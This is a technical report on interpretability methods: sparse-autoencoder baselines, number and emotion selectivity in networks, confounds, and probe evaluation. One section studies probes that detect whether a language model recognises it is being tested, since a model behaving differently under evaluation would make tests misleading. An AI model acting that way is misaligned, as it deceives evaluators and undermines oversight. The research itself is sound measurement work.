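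Korznikov and colleagues' main point is that good scores don't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the real features. The better evidence for this comes from their experiment that uses no baselines. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on those activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

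### How reliable are the scores?

Small gaps between a trained system and a null model mean little if the score is noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. He ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. He calculated that two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.035 for probing with one feature, and 0.016 for interpretability, to show a real difference.

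Chanin's autoencoder was trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B as the one in the table above, so his figures are a rough guide to reading Korznikov and colleagues' results. One run of each would be too few to tell whether a gap of 0.03 in probing is real. The same gap in interpretability is probably real, even though it came from single runs. For editing, the noise in the test is tiny compared with the variation between autoencoders trained from different seeds.

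Chanin also tracked the scores during training by comparing partly trained autoencoders. Two of the six measures, when calculated over 500 features, fell as training continued, so someone relying on them would conclude that training makes an autoencoder worse. Both involve switching off the features most related to a concept and measuring the effect on probes. One of the two also fell at its standard setting for two of the four autoencoders. Chanin recommends against using either measure. The most reliable alternative was a version of the probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

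When a null model matches a trained system, a better measure may still distinguish them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, contrasts Korznikov and colleagues' results with a test by Makelov and colleagues in which a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. The task was to control how a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary".

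A random dictionary also does worse. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares trained features with random directions, keeping only the 24 strongest activations for each token in both cases. A language model named the features, and *SAE-Audit* then tested the names on new passages. The trained features scored higher throughout, but the random ones still had some value. The difference between the two scores is therefore more informative than either score alone.

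### "Not learned" is not "not there"

Some researchers treat selectivity in an untrained network as a finding in its own right. In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021) found that 8.5% of the units they examined in an untrained network were number-selective. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) made a similar argument for faces in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. Both groups hold that an architecture can produce real selectivity without learning.

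The idea is an attractive explanation of animal behaviour. Monkeys never trained on number have neurons selective for it, and human infants can tell some quantities apart. If random connections are enough to produce such neurons, no special mechanism for number has to evolve or be learned.

Random weights could make a unit prefer four dots even if no unit in the previous layer does. Suppose one unit's activations for 1, 4 and 16 dots are 0, 2 and 3, and another's are 0, 1 and 3. Both respond most to 16 dots. A unit in the next layer that adds the first and subtracts the second will have activations of 0, 1 and 0, so it responds most to four. With thousands of units and random weights, many such combinations will arise by chance.

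The same observation can therefore refute one claim and support another. If an untrained network has as many number-selective units as a trained one, this counts against the claim that learning to recognise objects produced them. Of the five claims at the start of this report, the claim of gain fails. Response and readability may still be true, because this finding doesn't show that the units are absent or that their responses are unrelated to number.

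The claim that architecture alone produces a sense of number also needs a null model. The pictures given to an untrained network already contain the dots, and the network may just pass that information along. To show that the architecture contributes something, researchers would have to compare the untrained network with a random network of a different design, or with the raw pixels, using the same classifier on both. If the classifier did as well on the pixels, it would be more accurate to say that the architecture preserves information about number than that it produces a sense of number.

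### What training adds to number

In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 20 copies of AlexNet before and after training on ImageNet, looking for differences that a count of selective units would miss. Their co-author Jang also worked on the earlier studies of untrained networks.

A study using essentially the same selection rule as Nasr and colleagues found that 7.7% of units in one layer were number-selective before training and 5.7% after. This drop does not mean that responses to number became weaker, because a unit must also meet two other conditions to count as selective. The selective units in the trained networks were more sharply tuned than those in the untrained ones.

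Cho and colleagues then trained a classifier to judge, from 256 selective units, which of two pictures had more dots. It was right 84.5% of the time with the untrained networks and 85.4% with the trained ones. Untrained networks also did well when the dots and backgrounds had other colours.

The harder task used pictures with both black and white dots. The classifier had to choose the picture with the larger proportion of white dots, even if it had fewer white dots. For example, two white dots out of three is a larger proportion than six out of twelve. The table shows how often the classifier was right.

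| | Untrained | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and proportion agree | 76.9% | 78.9% | 52.3% |
| Number and proportion conflict | 49.9% | 60.6% | 72.5% |
| All pairs | 71.5% | 75.2% | 56.4% |

When the cues conflicted, the untrained networks scored 49.9%, about the same as guessing, while the trained ones scored 60.6%. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that training separates number from proportion, so that one interferes less with the other.

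The conflict score alone doesn't show how well a network judges proportion. A classifier that only counted white dots would get every pair right when the cues agreed and every pair wrong when they conflicted. One that favored fewer white dots could do well on conflicts without judging proportion well. The networks trained on noise must have had a similar bias, since they had the highest conflict score of the three and the lowest score overall. Ordinary training raised accuracy by less than four points across all pairs, four in five of which had cues that agreed.

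Judging proportion also differs from judging number. Cho and colleagues ran the reverse test too, in which the classifier had to choose the picture with more dots when the two differed by a single dot. Accuracy rose from 58.4% before training to 68.1% after when proportion favored the wrong picture, and from 57.4% to 71.3% when it favored the right one. Because accuracy rose in both cases, this is more direct evidence that training improves the information about number.

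The results depended on the training method. SimCLR trains a network without labels by teaching it to match two altered versions of the same photograph. A decoder identified the exact number of dots, from 1 to 30, with 21.4% accuracy for both AlexNets trained this way and untrained ones. But the trained networks scored 68.4% on the conflicts about number, compared with 58.4% for untrained networks. Training seems to have changed how number was arranged in the activations without making the exact number easier to decode.

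By contrast, networks trained on ImageNet with shuffled labels identified the exact number only 4.9% of the time. Training can evidently destroy information that random weights preserve. If researchers used a shuffled-label network as their only null model, an untrained network would appear to have learned about number.

Cho and colleagues repeated the proportion test on 11 other architectures, mostly with one network of each kind. Conflict accuracy was higher after training in all of them, often by much more than in AlexNet. In ResNet-50 it rose from 49.9% to 82.4%, and in the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from 61.9% to 95.0%.

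Some of these gains may be exaggerated because the classifiers did not work properly on the untrained networks. With the untrained ViT-B/16, a decoder for the exact number was right only 5.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% expected from guessing. A second classifier, using the same layer, could tell which of two pictures had more dots 96.8% of the time, so the first decoder missed most of the information that was there. With the untrained version of another transformer, DeiT III, the classifier scored exactly 50.0% in every condition of all three tests with conflicting cues, which is what it would score by giving the same answer every time.

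A likely reason is the scale of the activations, which may vary far less from picture to picture in an untrained network than in a trained one. Cho and colleagues used the raw activations and the same decoder settings throughout. Rescaling the activations and tuning the decoder separately for each network would make the comparison fair.

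## Is the network responding to the concept or to something that goes with it?

Pictures with more dots usually also have a larger total dot area, more edges and more crowding. A property that changes along with the concept under study is a confound, and a unit may respond to the confound instead of the concept. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one does not solve this problem, because training can teach a network to respond to total area as easily as to number.

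### Why dots cannot differ in number alone

Suppose a picture shows n equal dots, each with area a, inside a region of area F. (Researchers usually measure the region by its convex hull, the outline that a rubber band stretched around all the dots would make.) Then:

total area = n × a

density = n / F

total edge length = 2 × √(π × n × total area)

When the number of dots increases, either their total area increases or the dots get smaller. Likewise, either their density increases or the region they cover grows. A researcher can choose which properties vary with number, but can't hold all of them constant. Karami (2025) describes an earlier brain imaging study that held total area constant, which made dot size and density perfectly correlated with number.

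Nasr and colleagues used three sets of pictures for this reason. The table shows how each set changes when the number of items goes from 6 to 24.

| | Standard set | First control set | Second control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of one item (pixels) | 154 → 154 | 200 → 50 | not fixed |
| Total area (pixels) | 920 → 3,700 | 1,200 → 1,200 | not fixed |
| Total edge length (pixels) | 260 → 1,060 | 300 → 600 | not fixed |
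| Convex hull | not fixed | not fixed directly | constant circumference |

The first control set also fixed the average distance between dots. If that means the average over all pairs, the dots always spread over roughly the same region, so 24 dots are about four times as dense as 6. If it means the average distance to the nearest neighbour, density stays the same and the region grows with the number of dots. In the second control set, the outline is constant, so density rises with number.

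Total area can't explain a response to number in the first control set, and the convex hull can't explain one in the second. Total edge length is harder to exclude because it rises with number in the standard set and the first control set, and can also rise in the second. It is also easy for an image network to use, since the early layers contain many units that respond to edges. A unit that followed edge length would respond more steeply to number in the standard set than in the first control set, so the ANOVA could reject it, but only with enough images to detect the difference.

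### Measuring how much each cue contributes

In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019) measured the influence of the other cues instead of trying to eliminate them. They described each picture by its number of dots, its "size" and its "spacing", which they could vary independently. Size combines the area of one dot with the total area of the dots, and spacing combines the area of the region containing the dots with their density. They asked 40 people which of two pictures had more dots, then fitted a regression that predicted each choice from the ratios between the two pictures in number, size and spacing.

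People were right 83% of the time, and number influenced their choices far more than anything else. But 35 of the 40 also showed some influence of size or spacing. Requiring a sense of number to ignore every other cue therefore sets a standard that most people don't meet.

Testolin and colleagues gave the same task to 144 networks that had learned from dot pictures without labels. For each network, a simple classifier learned to pick the picture with more dots. The researchers then compared the direction defined by the three regression coefficients with the direction of each visual property. After one pass through the training pictures, the direction of the networks' choices was closer to total edge length (12 degrees away) than to number (16 degrees). After 200 passes, it was closer to number (4 degrees, against 16 for edge length).

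Number and edge length are hard to distinguish because their directions are only about 18 degrees apart. If "size" is the product of dot area and total area, multiplying the number of dots by 16 at constant size and spacing multiplies total edge length by 8. A test of only whether choices followed number could easily have missed that the less-trained networks' choices matched edge length better.

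Testolin (2024) found that number and continuous quantities also go together in natural scenes, in a pattern that is stable across datasets. A network trained on photographs therefore gets few examples that could teach it to tell number apart from those quantities.

### From dots to whole scenes

Even perfectly controlled experiments with dot patterns can show only that a response generalises across dot patterns. In *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) generated photorealistic pictures that also varied the kind of object and the scene around it. They could read the number of objects from the joint activity of many units, even across changes of object and scene, in convolutional networks trained to recognise objects, but not in untrained networks, whose activations seemed to reflect simple visual statistics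 of the whole scene.

This suggests that number-selective units in untrained networks may do well with dots because simple visual statistics are a good guide to number in dot pictures. The untrained networks' failure is weaker evidence than the trained networks' success, though, because a decoder can also fail when it is less suited to one network's activations than to another's.

A population of units can represent number without depending on the units that researchers identified as number detectors using pictures of dots. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Truong, 2024) tested this by pruning, keeping only the units most relevant to behaviour. The supposed number detectors were not critical to how the population represented number. The dot test may therefore have picked out units that respond to something peculiar to dot pictures.

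In *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023) used photographs in which people had already marked between one and seven objects. They selected 61 of AlexNet's 1,000 output units because their average activation rose or fell steadily with the number of objects, and trained a small network to estimate that number from the units' activations. They then used its estimates to decide which of two new photographs had more objects, and were right 72% of the time when the numbers differed by three.

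To find out what the estimates depended on, Wu and colleagues altered the photographs:

- With everything except the objects blacked out, accuracy fell to 66%.
- With the background blacked out and the objects replaced by random noise, the ability to compare numbers disappeared.
- With the objects blacked out and the background left in place, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance.
- With the photographs scrambled in a way that kept the amount of fine and coarse detail, accuracy fell to chance for differences of up to three.

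They conclude that most of the information comes from the objects and that the background complements it. But the background result also suggests a confound, because some kinds of scene, such as a street or a dinner table, usually contain more objects than others. A network that recognised the scene could therefore estimate the number without detecting each object. Chapalain and colleagues' design guards against this better, because they tested whether number could be decoded across different scenes.

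The noise and scrambling results are also less decisive than they look, because the small network had learned only from intact photographs and may have failed on the altered ones only because they were unfamiliar. Training a new decoder on the altered photographs would show whether they still contained usable information about number.

### Emotion, or what emotional pictures show?

Emotion lacks the exact definition that number has, so its confounds are harder even to list. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* tested VGG-16, an image network trained to recognise objects, on two libraries of photographs that people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. It looked for filters that responded most strongly to pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures.

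For each filter, the researchers computed a version of d-prime for each of the three categories and took the category with the highest value as the filter's preference, so every filter had one. They discarded the 20% with the weakest preferences in each library and kept filters that preferred the same category in both. If preferences were random and evenly spread, about 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/3, or 21%, of the filters would still qualify. The researchers therefore compared their counts of selective filters with the overlap between random sets of filters, and the counts were higher in every layer. From the fifth layer on, they were also higher than in a VGG-16 with random weights.

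These comparisons show that the preferences are not accidental and that training matters, but not that the filters respond to emotion. If unpleasant pictures more often contain snakes, weapons or wounds, a filter that learned to detect snakes will respond more strongly to unpleasant pictures in both libraries. The study tested several such explanations.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result |
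|---|---|---|
| Colour | Greyscale versions of all the pictures | Excluded |
| Coarse visual structure | A classifier given a standard summary of each picture's low-level features | Could not predict the emotion category |
| Kind of object | An ANOVA with both emotion and object category | Stronger responses to emotion, but interactions in deeper layers |
| Faces | None | Open |
| Animals and people | None | Open |

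The researchers call the object analysis preliminary because there were few pictures of each kind of object. The interactions deserve more attention than the comparison of strengths. For example, if a filter responds more to unpleasant animals than to pleasant ones, but responds equally to unpleasant and pleasant buildings, then "unpleasant" is a poor description of what it detects.

Silencing the filters doesn't show whether they respond to unpleasantness itself or to things that go with it. The researchers trained a new output layer to recognise unpleasant pictures. In the layer where silencing had the largest effect, switching off the "unpleasant" filters lowered the output layer's F1 score on one library from 0.62 to 0.13, while switching off random filters made almost no difference. But the result would be the same if those filters responded to snakes and wounds, and the output layer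 relied on these to recognise unpleasant pictures.

### Words that accompany reasoning

In text, a concept can be confounded with the words that often accompany it. When language models reason step by step, they use words such as "wait", "but" and "let" more often than most web pages do. A search for sparse-autoencoder features that are more active on reasoning could easily return features that respond to these words.

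Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features respond to reasoning or to tokens that often appear with it. They compared 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text, each 64 tokens long, and kept the 100 features whose activation differed most. The average difference was between 0.7 and 1.0 standard deviations. For each feature, they then took a few of the tokens that activated it most, usually three, and inserted them into ordinary web text. If the feature tracked reasoning, the inserted tokens should have had little effect on its activation.

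Inserting the tokens noticeably activated between 45% and 90% of the features in the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, and 43% in two combinations with older models. A feature counted as activated if its activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations under any of eight ways of inserting the tokens. Taking the best of eight could inflate the count, but chance alone would add little, because with 500 passages in each condition, a feature with no real effect would show an increase that large less than once in 1,000 tests.

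The low threshold is a bigger concern, because a feature can be slightly sensitive to a word and still depend mostly on context. Ma and colleagues also report the size of the activations for one layer of Gemma-3-12B. Inserting a few tokens into web text raised the mean from 417 to 550, which is 94% of the way to the 558 measured on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so a few very active features seem to account for most of the change in the mean.

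The researchers then examined 248 features that had not responded to the inserted tokens. They used another language model to propose what each feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. That model classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

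This is good evidence against the simple label "reasoning", but the test is strict for any feature. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind, so even a feature that tracked reasoning most of the time could fail. Running the same search on features known to track a concept would show how often it wrongly rejects them. The result also applies only to single features, and a model could represent reasoning across many features at once.

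Ma and colleagues offer a reason why sparse autoencoders might capture particular words rather than the reasoning. Suppose reasoning text changes a layer's activations in two ways. The word "wait" causes a change of 1 unit in a single direction, and another 1 unit is spread over 100 directions that depend on the details of the argument, typically about 0.1 in each. Training a sparse autoencoder penalises feature activity, which in the idealised case shrinks each value by a fixed amount and sets values below that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the feature for "wait" keeps a value of 0.8, while the other 100 together keep about 1% of their squared size. The autoencoder therefore captures mostly the word, even though the model may represent the argument well.

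### Awareness of a test, or of its format?

Researchers have also trained probes to detect whether a language model represents that it is being tested. This matters because test results would be misleading if the model behaved differently during tests. The usual method compares activations on benchmark questions with activations on ordinary chats. But benchmark questions often come with four lettered answers and chats rarely do, so the probe may be detecting the format instead.

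Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a text's purpose (test or real use) from its format (benchmark or chat) by combining each purpose with each format. For the mismatched combinations, a language model rewrote real chat requests as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue dataset served as tests in a conversational format. The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified each kind of text as a test.

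| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Ordinary chats | Chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary chats | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly, even though the benchmark questions and chats had matching lengths. Rewriting chats in a formal style without the benchmark layout barely changed its output.

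Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but a simpler possibility is that it learned to recognise one collection of chats by its topics. All the non-test items, in both formats, began as requests from that collection, and none of the test items did. The probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, although those prompts are meant to test models.

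The data used to score such probes can have the same problem. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied a set of 400 items that several groups had used. The items labelled as tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about the model itself, and the others were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.993. A probe can therefore score well on this set by detecting words such as "choices" or "write".

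Noël also estimated how much of the published scores such cues could produce. The published method finds a direction by averaging the differences between paired prompts. Noël reversed about half of those differences, chosen at random, which makes the direction meaningless but leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Across four models and two prompt layouts, these meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

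### Designs that separate a concept from its confounds

The most thorough remedy is a factorial design, which combines every level of the concept with every level of the nuisance variables, so that they are uncorrelated across the whole set. The number of combinations grows quickly: sixteen numbers and three levels of each of five nuisance variables require 3,888 kinds of picture. Some combinations are impossible, since number and dot size together determine total area. The labels also have to vary independently of where the items came from, which they did not do in Devbunova's four groups.

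A cue-conflict test needs fewer items because it uses cases where two explanations predict opposite results. Suppose a network has to pick the picture with more dots, and one picture has 12 small dots covering 600 pixels while the other has 6 large dots covering 1,200. A network that follows number picks the first, and one that follows total area picks the second. The test also needs pairs in which number and area agree, because a network that always picked the smaller area would get every conflict pair right.

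A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ only in the concept. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic, and differ only in wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. This removes many confounds, but the wording itself remains one. Noël's pairs had identical task text and differed only in the framing around it. Directions built from the same framings and different tasks were nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.9995), but the similarity averaged only 0.37 when the framings differed, so much of each direction reflected the particular words chosen.

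The choice of words could reverse a conclusion. Noël tested four models of different sizes with 36 combinations of framings. Scores rose with model size for 21 of the combinations and fell for the other 15. Minimal pairs should therefore express the concept in many ways, and researchers should report the result for each.

Transfer tests train a decoder on one format and test it on another, ideally one that lacks the suspected cue. *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model* (Thompson, 2024) used this approach to test whether a network built to count could count unfamiliar objects. Success is strong evidence that the result doesn't depend on any cue the new format lacks. Failure is harder to interpret, because the new format may have changed the activations in ways unrelated to the concept. When probes for truth fail on negated sentences, the failure is hard to interpret for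 the same reason.

When researchers can't construct the inputs, for example when they use photographs, they can measure the nuisance variables and include them in a regression. This works poorly when the variables are strongly correlated. If number and total edge length have a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty about the effect of number is about three times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. If the dots in each image are the same size and the variables are on logarithmic scales, number and total area determine edge length exactly, so no regression can estimate separate effects for all three. The method also depends on measuring the right variables and modeling their effects with the right mathematical form. If a unit responds to the square root of total area but the regression assumes a linear relationship, some of the effect of area may appear as an effect of number.

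### What controls can and cannot establish

Controls cannot exclude every confound, because any set of test pictures is finite and there are always other rules that match number on those pictures but differ from it on others. A researcher can add pictures that distinguish number from one of these rules, but infinitely many remain.

The number of dots in a picture can be calculated from other quantities. It equals the density of the dots multiplied by the area of the region and, if the dots are all the same size, their total area divided by the area of one dot. A network that computed number in either way would pass every possible test on pictures of equal-sized dots. Calling total area a confound would make little sense if the network used it to work out the right answer. The debate over whether people perceive number directly or estimate it from other quantities is partly about this. Behaviour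 on such pictures can't show which method is being used, and whether the method matters depends on whether the claim is about what the network represents or how it computes it.

Most of the remaining rules are too contrived to take seriously, and the plausible ones make predictions that researchers can test. Researchers can reasonably make claims only about the alternatives they have tested and the range of inputs they have used. Such a claim might read, "For 1 to 30 dots, with dot size and spacing varied independently of number, number explains 60% of the variance in this unit's activation, while size and spacing together explain less than 5%. The preference also holds for photographs of objects and scenes that were not used to select the unit." Anyone who doubts this claim can propose another cue and test whether it predicts the unit's activation better than number does.

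## What does a successful probe show?

A probe combines the activations of many units, so it can find a concept that no single unit tracks. Confounds can distort its results, as they can in tests of single units. Unlike those tests, a probe also learns from labels, so some of its success may come from what it learned rather than from what the network contains.

### How to train and test a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations carry the truth of a statement. The procedure that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, follow is typical:

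1. Collect texts and label each one 1 (true) or 0 (false).
2. Run every text through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and record one layer's activations at the last token. In most language models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text.
3. Divide the texts into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
4. Fit the probe to the training set. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−s). Fitting adjusts the weights to make the correct labels more probable, usually with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising.
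5. Use the validation set to choose the layer and the size of the penalty.
6. Measure accuracy or AUC on the test set, which played no part in the earlier steps.

High accuracy on new examples shows that a probe did more than memorise its training examples, but it leaves three possible explanations. If the probe predicts the number of dots in a picture, the network may have arranged its activations so that the number is easy to read from them. The activations may instead record only where each dot is, and a flexible probe may have learned to count the dots. Or the number may be easy to work out from a simple property of the picture, such as its total brightness, which almost any network would preserve in its activations.

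### Random labels as a test of the probe

A probe may have learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang test for this with control tasks, which give each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag for the probe to memorise. The random tags have roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. A probe can't learn the tags of words missing from its training set, which limits its control accuracy.

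The table compares the two probes described earlier (the first two rows) with two others. All four read the first layer of ELMo, a language model with an embedding layer followed by two layers that use context.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Control-task gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
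| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task but made memorising much harder. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, did not help. With dropout, the gap for the 1,000-unit probe was 4.1.

A small gap shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags. A more direct check is to test the probe only on words that were not in its training set, because memorised tags don't help with those words.

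The gap also depends on the layer. The linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its gap was larger (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, so probes there may rely more on word identity than on anything like part of speech.

Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, since random tags are easier to learn from activations that clearly identify words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar objection. Its probe, which prompts the language model instead of attaching a classifier, reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags. Hewitt and Liang's measure would therefore rank it as the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested that it learned the least on its own.

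### Measuring how hard the concept was to learn

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. In its example, Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01.

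Bob also needs the probe. In the method called online coding, Alice never sends it, because both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without a probe, which takes log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
2. Both train a probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block.
3. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

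The total length of the message is

online codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. Voita and Titov ended the blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of about 950,000 words. With 45 tags, the first block took about 5,200 bits. If a probe can learn the concept from few examples, the later and much larger blocks are cheap to send.

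The table shows their results for ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Without any probe, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags (kilobits) | Codelength, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

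On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, but it needed far more data to reach that accuracy. Codelength was also more stable than accuracy, since changing the random seed could reverse the order of the first and second layers by accuracy but not by codelength.

The first layer is better for parts of speech when measured by codelength, but the second is better when measured by the control-task gap. The gap increases when words are harder to identify from a layer, whereas codelength depends only on how easily a probe can learn the real tags. Codelength therefore seems the better measure of how easily a probe can extract parts of speech from a layer, although it doesn't show whether the probe infers them from word identity.

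Part of the difference in codelength between real and random tags doesn't depend on the network. Random tags follow no rule, so Alice has to send each word's tag almost in full the first time the word appears, whatever the activations are like. Comparing codelengths for the same labels on two sets of activations, such as those of trained and random networks, is more informative. Even then, a short code can reflect a confound, because a probe may learn a simple cue such as brightness from very few examples.

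### Can activations contain more information than the input?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of separating what the probe learned from what the representation contains. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

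I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Their argument then takes three steps:

1. The network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't carry any information about the property that the sentence lacks. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality.
2. Two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could work out the sentence from the activations.
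3. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

The same reasoning applies to pictures of dots, and to an untrained network as long as different inputs produce different activations. A perfect probe would then do equally well on raw pixels, an untrained network and a trained one. The claim of gain, one of the five claims at the start of this report, would therefore always fail.

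Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. A probe's average code length can't be shorter than H(T | R), so a better probe gives a closer estimate of H(T | R). They also question why Hewitt and Liang penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

The usual reply is that what matters is how easy the information is to extract. An encrypted photograph contains all the information in the original, but nobody would say the encrypted version represents the number of objects in the picture. A linear probe is a useful standard because, like a unit in the next layer, it multiplies activations by weights and adds them up. If a linear probe can extract a concept, the next layer could also extract it in one step.

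Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction matters and ask for a rigorous definition of it. Codelength is one candidate. *Pareto Probing* (2020), a follow-up by Pimentel and others, treats probing as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, because researchers could easily game either alone. For example, a probe that always gives the most common label is as simple as possible but useless.

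Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment shows how far real probes are from perfect ones. They trained deep probes on BERT's activations and on fastText embeddings, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information as fastText's embeddings, since they identify the word and also reflect its context. But in six of 11 languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT. In Basque, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, so even their estimates partly measure how easy the information is to extract.

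They also report that BERT provides at most 12% more information than fastText about the grammatical relation between two words. That figure is a share of the total uncertainty about the relation, which is 4.48 bits in English. FastText leaves 1.00 bit of this and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains with fastText.

A claim that a probe does better on a layer than on the raw input therefore has to specify the kind of probe and the amount of training data. For example, an experiment can test the claim that a linear probe trained on 1,000 pictures predicts the number of objects better from a given layer than from the pixels.

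### Do sparse-autoencoder features make concepts easier to read?

An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain more information than the activations. But they might make a concept easier to extract. If one feature corresponds to the concept, a probe that uses only a few features should need less data and be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these regressions with five kinds of ordinary probe trained on the raw activations.

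Selecting from so many probes by test score would make the best score misleadingly high, so the researchers chose the best method for each dataset by its validation score. They did this once with the autoencoder probes and once without, then compared the test scores of the two choices. With plenty of balanced training data, an autoencoder probe was the best candidate in 14 of the 113 datasets, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

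The researchers expected autoencoder probes to help more in harder conditions, but found no improvement on average when there were as few as two training examples, very unequal classes or many wrong labels. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

These results come from two language models and the autoencoders available for them in early 2025. If autoencoders recovered the concepts that a model uses, we might expect their features to help most when data are scarce. The results therefore weaken one argument for the features, but they don't show that the features are meaningless.

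### Properties that the training task never needed

A readable concept need not be one that the network learned for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task.

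They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after training on past-tense pairs alone and 82.9% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The verbs in the probe's test set did not appear in its training set, so the probe can't have got these results by memorising verbs.

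Much of the information came from word embeddings taken from an earlier model. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, accuracy for the same type of network trained on all the pairs fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. It remained above chance even when tense was useless for the task.

Some present-tense sentences probably got past the restriction to the past tense, because the automatic rule that selected the pairs agreed with existing tense labels only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it from the activations with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information.

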